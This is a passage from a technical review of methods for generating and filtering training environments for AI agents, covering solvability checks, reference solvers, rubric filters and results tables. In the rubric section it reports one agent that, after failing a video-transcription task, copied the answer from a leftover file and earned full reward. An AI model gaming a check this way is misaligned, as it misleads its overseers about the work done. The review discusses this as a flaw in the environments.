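|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Inkling-Small | 10.0 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 points | 0.1 points |

The order matches, but this is weak evidence. Each hint lift comes from about 40 matched pairs, so lifts of 10 and 5 points differ by only two attempts. With four authors, the order could also match by chance. The clearer result is that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote the hardest games in the duels, but training on them brought almost no benefit.

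Running the duels cost about $5,400, most of it for attempts to solve the games. Writing the games cost $822.

### Generators that aim for partial success

Three other systems from August to October 2026 also start from an agent's weaknesses, but they look for tasks that the agent sometimes solves: *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and WEDGE (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, 2026). The table compares them with the two systems above.

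| System | What the generator receives | Success rate it seeks | Protection against impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| COvolve | The policies, their probabilities and their current score | As low as possible | Hand-written checks for each area |
| Environment Duels | Summary results and three pairs of attempts | Low without the hint, high with it | Author's review and a later audit |
| EnvHarness | Five attempts at the original task and five at each new version | Between the extremes, and 40–60% in one test | Rejection of versions that look unsolvable |
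| Envs-FORGE | The agent's success rate on the original task | 50% | The task's own solution must pass its tests |
| WEDGE | Measurements from 15 successes and 15 failures | Two or three successes in five | A path check and successful attempts |

### EnvHarness: changing tasks without rewriting them

EnvHarness adds a layer of code between an existing benchmark and the agent without changing the benchmark's own code. One kind of component changes the starting situation, for example by hiding a mug that the agent has to find in a drawer. Another changes the interaction by blocking certain actions or shortening what the agent sees. The original program still decides whether the agent succeeded, so the language model cannot introduce errors into that check.

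The model that designs these changes starts with five attempts by the agent at the original task. It makes the task harder if the agent always succeeds and easier if the agent struggles. It tests each new version with five fresh attempts and can revise it for up to five rounds. According to the prompt, an impossible task with a success rate of 0 is as useless as a trivial task with a success rate of 1.

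This can control difficulty well. In a test on 100 household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld, the agent's success rate was between 40% and 60% on 6% of the tasks before the changes and on 80% after them. However, five attempts are a crude check of solvability. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will fail all five attempts about 59% of the time, which could make the task look impossible.

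Huang and colleagues then had a language model extract written advice, which they call skills, from attempts at the altered tasks. They gave the agent this advice and tested it on unaltered tasks it had not seen.

| Benchmark | No advice | Advice from original tasks | Advice from EnvHarness tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld household tasks | 61.7% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| WebArena websites | 38.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% |
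| SWE-bench Verified | 47.7% | 49.9% | 52.6% |
| OfficeQA | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.2% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.4% | 45.9% | 49.2% |

EnvHarness performed best on all five benchmarks. That consistency is stronger evidence than any single result, since the gain on SWE-bench Verified, for example, is about as large as the variation between runs. The method also had trouble once the agent improved. By the third round of software tasks, the agent solved about a third of the tasks in every initial attempt. The designer found no acceptable change to these tasks, because each version left the success rate unchanged or reduced it to zero.

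Some of the changes would make misleading tests. Whenever the agent tried to run pytest, a standard tool for testing Python code, in the usual way, one component reported that it was not installed. Another silently damaged the indentation of files when the agent edited them with a particular command. These obstacles can teach useful habits, such as checking one's work, but they can also make an agent fail because of a fault the generator invented. The benchmark's original success check cannot show whether that fault is realistic.

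### Envs-FORGE: choosing how to change each task

Envs-FORGE generates tasks for agents that use the command line. It starts with 100 existing tasks and measures the agent's success rate on each. It can make a task harder, make it easier or vary it at about the same difficulty. Each change can keep the same skills or move to neighbouring ones, which gives six options.

The system predicts the new success rate with fixed adjustments. Making a task harder with the same skills lowers the prediction by 25 points, and making it easier raises it by 25. The adjustment is about 16 points if the change moves to neighbouring skills. Each option then gets a score that peaks at a predicted success rate of 50%:

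$$F = \exp\left(-\frac{(\tilde{p}-0.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the predicted success rate. If the agent solves a task 80% of the time, making it harder with the same skills gives $\tilde{p}$ = 55% and a score of about 0.97, compared with about 0.32 if the difficulty stays the same. If the agent never solves a task, the best option is to make it easier.

A language model then rewrites the instructions, files, solution, tests and software environment together. The system accepts the new task only if the solution passes the tests. This shows that the tests can be passed, but the same model wrote both, so they may share a mistake or depend on something missing from the instructions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted success rate is only a guess. The acceptance check does not measure how the agent performs on the finished task.

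Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters on 100 accepted tasks. Its success rate rose by 9.2 points to 49.2% on tb-core and by 6.4 points to 29.4% on tb-2.0, which are both sets of command-line tasks, and by 3.7 points to 77.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The best methods that treated every task the same way came within 2.4, 2.1 and 1.3 points of these results, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing a change for each task. Wu and colleagues did not test their system without its selection step.

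### WEDGE: finding the conditions behind failures

WEDGE, designed for agents that search simulated homes for an object, looks for a pattern in the agent's failures before it generates anything. A language model compares 15 successful and 15 failed episodes, using measurements such as the number of rooms on the route. It then proposes features that might explain the failures and writes code to calculate them.

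WEDGE keeps only the features that pass a statistical check on a larger set of episodes. Among other requirements, success rates must differ by at least 10 points between the third of episodes with the feature's lowest values and the third with its highest. WEDGE then targets the feature with the largest gap. For the agent DD-PPO, that feature was the share of the target's room with a clear view of the target. For Uni-NaVid and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was the share of the route that the agent must travel before the target first comes into view.

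To create new episodes with this weakness, WEDGE moves the target, changes the starting point or generates another house. It discards any episode without a valid path, runs the agent five times on each of the rest, and keeps those with two or three successes. An episode on which the agent's true success rate is 50% passes this filter about 63% of the time, compared with about 8% if the rate is 10% or 90%.

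Zhang and colleagues compared one round of WEDGE with training on the same amount of data, chosen either at random or because the agent had often failed. Gemini's weights are not public, so they put a successful example in its prompt instead of training it. The table shows success rates in new episodes.

| Agent | Before | Random data | Data from failures | WEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% |
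| Uni-NaVid | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% |

WEDGE produced the best results for all three agents, though its lead over data from failures was small for two of them. For Gemini, the difference was about six of 300 episodes. Matching difficulty to the agent also helped DD-PPO, which reached 85.4% after training on the 668 environments that passed the five-attempt filter, compared with 84.4% after training on all 4,215 that matched its weakness.

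The method needs a simulator with measurable features that a program can change, and Zhang and colleagues have tested it only on searching for objects indoors. For testing, its diagnosis may be more useful than the environments it generates. Developers can learn more from a statement such as "the agent often fails when most of the route is out of sight of the target" than from a list of failed episodes, and the diagnosis can use episodes that the agent would never solve. But the statistics don't show that a better agent would have succeeded. Two very different agents had the same main weakness, with gaps of 37.3 and 37.6 points, so long routes without a view of the target may be hard for any agent.

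## Checking that generated environments can be solved, 2025 to 2026

When every agent fails on a generated level, the level may be hard, impossible or broken, and the failures alone do not show which. COvolve's hand-written route checks and the audit in *Environment Duels* were two attempts to find out. Developers can test whether the goal is reachable, run the environment and look for faults, have a strong agent try it, or build it around a problem they have already solved. These methods differ in what they prove, and some that work well for choosing training levels remove the levels a tester needs.

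### Testing whether the goal is reachable

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues generate an instruction along with each level. Each level has one to six rooms, which are connected by doors and contain coloured keys, balls and squares. An instruction has one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. A step can require any of 889 conditions, so a random instruction usually refers to objects that aren't in the level.

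Their solvability check works as follows:

1. It lists the objects the agent can reach without unlocking a door.
2. It tests whether those objects are enough to complete the next step of the instruction.
3. If not, it unlocks a door whose key is within reach and adds the objects behind it.
4. It explores the different orders in which the agent could unlock doors, and accepts the problem if any order allows every step.

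The order matters because unlocking a door can make a task impossible. If the last step is to stand in front of a locked green door, an agent that has already unlocked the only one in the level cannot finish.

The table shows the share of solvable problems in batches of 4,096. Instructions fitted to a level mention only objects in that level.

| Type of instruction | Instruction and level drawn independently | Instruction fitted to the level |
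|---|---|---|
| Single sequence of steps | 2.7% | 83.4% |
| Alternative sequences allowed | 3.9% | 84.8% |

Long instructions rarely match a level by chance. In six-room levels with many objects, 30.9% of independently drawn one-step instructions were solvable, but only 0.6% of five-step ones were. Fitting the instruction to the level made every one-room problem solvable, but some problems in larger levels, where doors can be locked, were still unsolvable.

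Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used the check to measure solvability and build test sets, but not to filter training levels, so their experiments show how well regret scoring alone removes unsolvable problems. Under independent sampling, domain randomization produced agents that solved almost no problems, while robust PLR and ACCEL produced capable agents. The share of solvable problems in the buffers of robust PLR and ACCEL rose towards 100%, and it rose faster for ACCEL.

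When instructions fitted the levels, domain randomization reached a success rate of about 92% on hand-designed problems and caught up with robust PLR and ACCEL, which improved by only 1 to 3 points. Most of their earlier advantage had therefore come from avoiding impossible problems. Robust PLR did slightly worse than domain randomization with alternative sequences and fitted instructions.

The choice of score helps explain why the filtering worked. The experiments scored problems with MaxMC, and the agent earned a reward only for completing the instruction, so a problem could hardly score well until the agent had solved it. Using positive value loss as the score instead led to significantly worse agents. Unlike MaxMC, the reachability check also accepts solvable problems that the agent has never solved.

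The check considers objects, keys and doors, but not the number of moves, so it could accept a problem that takes longer than the 512-step limit. It also ignores what the agent can see. Some of the hand-designed problems require the agent to explore while leaving certain doors locked. An agent with a 5×5 view may open the wrong door before it has seen enough to choose correctly, a mistake it could reliably avoid only with a map. The check needs no trained agent, but people have to write a separate check for each kind of environment, which is much harder for a website or a software bug than for a grid.

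### Running the environment

Automatic tests can cover a wider range of environments. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 100 short themes and had it write an environment for each. Coding agents wrote the rules, a level generator and a validator, then repaired errors that appeared when the code ran. Each environment next had to pass three stages:

- Execution: an agent plays briefly, and the system removes environments that crash or hang.
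- Level generation: the generator makes several levels, and the validator checks basic properties such as whether the goal is reachable.
- Reliability: GPT-4o-mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 both play. If the weaker model consistently earns more, the system discards the environment because its rewards are probably close to random.

The table shows how many environments remained after each stage.

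| Stage | Themes from a language model | Themes that people had reviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Execution | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Level generation | 64 | 23 | 87 |
| Reliability | 45 | 20 | 65 |

Each environment cost $4.12 on average. Twenty-two of the 35 lost environments ran properly and passed their own validators but failed the comparison between models. Human review of the themes helped mainly by reducing contradictory rules.

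A validator can contain the same mistakes as the environment it checks, as with OMNI-EPIC's success checks. AutoEnv's validators also estimate the highest possible reward on each level, and agents sometimes exceed the estimate. An estimate that is too low can hide an avoidable failure, while one that is too high will make even a perfect agent appear to fall short.

The reliability stage flags an environment when the weaker model outscores the stronger one, so it cannot detect an impossible environment in which both score 0. In one environment that passed, three models scored 0, including DeepSeek-V3.1 after each of eight attempts to improve it with different learning methods. Those scores do not show whether the environment is broken or just very hard.

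This stage could also discard valuable test environments. When a weaker model outscores a stronger one, AutoEnv treats the result as a sign of faulty rewards, but MADRID used the same pattern to find TiZero's avoidable mistakes. The cause could be faulty rewards or a mistake by the stronger model, so a tester would need to inspect the environment before discarding it.

### Rubrics and reference solvers

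In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) filtered TMax, a pool of 14,399 generated environments for command-line agents. Each environment has an instruction, files and software, and tests that check whether the agent succeeded.

In the first stage, GPT-5.4 reads all three parts without running anything and applies a rubric with eight verdicts. One verdict is "clean", and the others cover faults such as weak tests, missing files and leaked answers. In the second stage, GPT-5.4 attempts each clean environment twice as a reference solver, and the filter discards any that the model fails both times.

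| Result | Environments | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the rubric | about 9,240 | 64% |
| Passed the rubric but unsolved in two attempts | about 1,650 | 11% |
| Passed both stages | about 3,500 | 24% |

The middle row is approximate because it is the pool minus the other two rows. By this estimate, GPT-5.4 failed to solve about a third of the environments it had judged sound. Yao and colleagues describe these as too difficult or incompatible with their training software, and the filter does not separate the two.

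Weak tests were the most common fault, affecting 40.4% of the TMax pool. TMax still had the highest pass rate of the three pools examined. In the other two, only 10.1% and 3.3% of environments passed the rubric.

The two stages catch different faults. In one task, the correct probability is 0.664799, but the tests check for 0.664815. An agent that follows the instruction will fail, so the reference solver would probably expose the fault. The rubric is needed when tests are too lenient or the answer is exposed, because the solver may then pass without doing the work. In one such task, an agent had to reconstruct text from a video. Its own attempt had a similarity of 0.368 to the right answer, below the required 0.85. It then copied the answer from a file left in the environment and earned full reward.

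The rubric works better for finding faults than for confirming that an environment is sound. Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 120 environments, 15 for each verdict, without seeing GPT-5.4's answers. Claude found faults in 94 of the 105 environments that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but agreed on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean. Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the filtered set probably still contains many faulty environments.

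Filtering appears to have helped training somewhat. Qwen3-8B trained on recorded examples averaged 12.5% on four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on 3,500 random TMax environments raised this to 17.7%, and the full method reached 19.4%. The full method also penalised repetitive commands, so filtering may not account for all of the 1.7-point difference.

### What a reference solver leaves out

Two failed attempts, like EnvHarness's five, are weak evidence that a task is impossible. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 sound tasks that a stronger agent can solve. The reference solver succeeds 90% of the time on 700 of them, 20% of the time on another 200, and never on the last 100. After two attempts at each task, the filter keeps about 693 of the first group, 72 of the second and none of the third. The harder tasks fall from 30% of the pool to about 9%.

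This may be acceptable when the tasks are for training a much weaker agent. In a test of the stronger agent, it would remove the 100 tasks that best show how the two agents differ, along with any failures of the stronger agent on those tasks. More attempts would recover most of the second group but none of the third.

Agents trained with robust PLR failed all 50 attempts at one of the problems that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues designed by hand. Agents trained with ACCEL succeeded twice in 50 attempts, and those trained with a version of ACCEL that starts from very simple problems succeeded four times. If the robust PLR agents had been the reference solvers, the filter would have rejected a problem that very similar agents could solve.

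Testers can avoid this loss by setting unsolved tasks aside for a stronger solver or closer inspection. A later success would show that a task can be solved, provided its tests are sound.

### Building an environment around a solved problem

A generator can avoid relying on a solver agent if it starts with a problem whose answer is known. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, do this in four steps:

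1. A program draws the parameters of a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order when storage is limited.
2. An ordinary solver, not a language model, computes the best possible result and the result of a simple default policy.
3. A language model receives the parameters and a passage from a real document. It writes a setting, a database, tools and instructions around the problem.
4. Automatic checks reject environments that do not run or that disagree with the solved problem.

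The agent has to discover hidden parameters, such as demand for each product, by using the tools. Its score is

$$r = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{u-u_0}{u^*-u_0}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the agent's result, $u_0$ is the default policy's result and $u^*$ is the best possible result. The clip keeps the score between 0 and 1. If the default policy earns $200, the best plan earns $1,000 and the agent earns $600, the score is 0.5. The agent's regret is 1 minus the score, also 0.5, on a scale where the default policy's regret is 1. PAIRED and MaxMC estimate the best possible return from the returns agents achieve, but here the solver computes it in advance.

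Shen and colleagues contrast this with writing the environment first and adding a scoring rule afterwards, which leaves developers to make the two agree. In one TMax environment, for example, the server accepts uploads only as a form with a named file field, but the test sends the file without the form, so correct work fails. This kind of mismatch is less likely when the rules and the score both come from one solved problem. However, their comparison of the two approaches is an argument about design. Their main experiments compare a model before and after training and do not measure how many faults each approach produces.

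The solver's guarantee applies to the mathematical problem, and the language model's code must still implement that problem correctly. In an audit of held-out environments, every environment ran, repeated runs gave the same outcomes, and no result exceeded the stored optimum. This is good evidence that the code is sound, but it does not prove that the optimum is reachable in the code.

The optimum also assumes full knowledge of the parameters, so an agent that has to spend turns measuring demand may be unable to reach it. To measure this effect, Shen and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three versions of the same problems. The table gives average scores over five problem families.

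| Version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Interactive, parameters revealed | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Interactive, parameters hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Hiding the parameters made little difference before training. The model could solve the mathematics but did badly when it had to act over many steps. For example, it spent most of a shared budget in the first few periods. Training raised its score with hidden parameters to 0.815, so it could have avoided about three-quarters of its original shortfall with the information it had. The remaining 0.06 difference between the interactive versions may partly reflect regret that no agent could avoid without knowing the parameters.

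This method can keep problems that a reference solver would reject. In one series, the agent chose items under a shared budget. With 11 items and 11 periods, the untrained model scored 0.085, although a copy of it had written the environments. After training on problems of that size, it scored 0.946. A filter that required good results from the untrained model would have removed problems that were solvable and useful.

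In exchange, the method produces a narrower range of environments. The 3,300 environments cost between one and three cents each, but the training set covers only three families of problem, and the evaluation covers eleven. The documents come from 28 subject areas, which changes the setting and vocabulary but not the underlying decision. Each family needs a known mathematical form and a working solver, which rules out tasks such as calming an angry customer. Training raised scores by an average of 0.63 on unseen optimization problems, but by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of problems with different decisions or limits on gathering information.

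Combining solved problems can produce a wider range of solvable ones. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, started with 300 small programs that compute answers to reasoning problems. They chained programs together when one's output could serve as another's input, and discarded chains that crashed or ran too long. In one type of puzzle, the model receives the starting value, the final result and the steps in shuffled order, and has to find an order that works. At least one such order exists because the computer has already run the steps in that order. A harder type adds steps that do not belong. Every puzzle of this type also had a known solution, but a small model earned almost no reward on them, so Xiang and colleagues left them out of their experiments with that model. If a program's description doesn't match its code, the stored answer will be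 wrong for the problem the model reads.

### What each method can detect

None of the four methods checks whether a level resembles the work the agent will eventually do. Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play builds decisions around real documents, but using real documents does not establish that people face those decisions. The table compares the methods on all five kinds of degenerate environment.

| Method | Unsolvable | Trivial | Defective | Nothing more to learn | Irrelevant to use |
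|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability check | Yes, if its model of the rules is right | No | No | No | No |
| Execution tests and validators | Some, if the validator is right | No | Crashes and some unreliable rewards | No | No |
| Rubric and reference solver | Most, but also rejects hard solvable levels | Tasks that require no real work | Many, though some pass both stages | No | No |
| Construction from a known solution | Prevents most, if the code is faithful | No | Prevents many mismatches between rules and score | Partly, by comparing hidden and revealed parameters | No |
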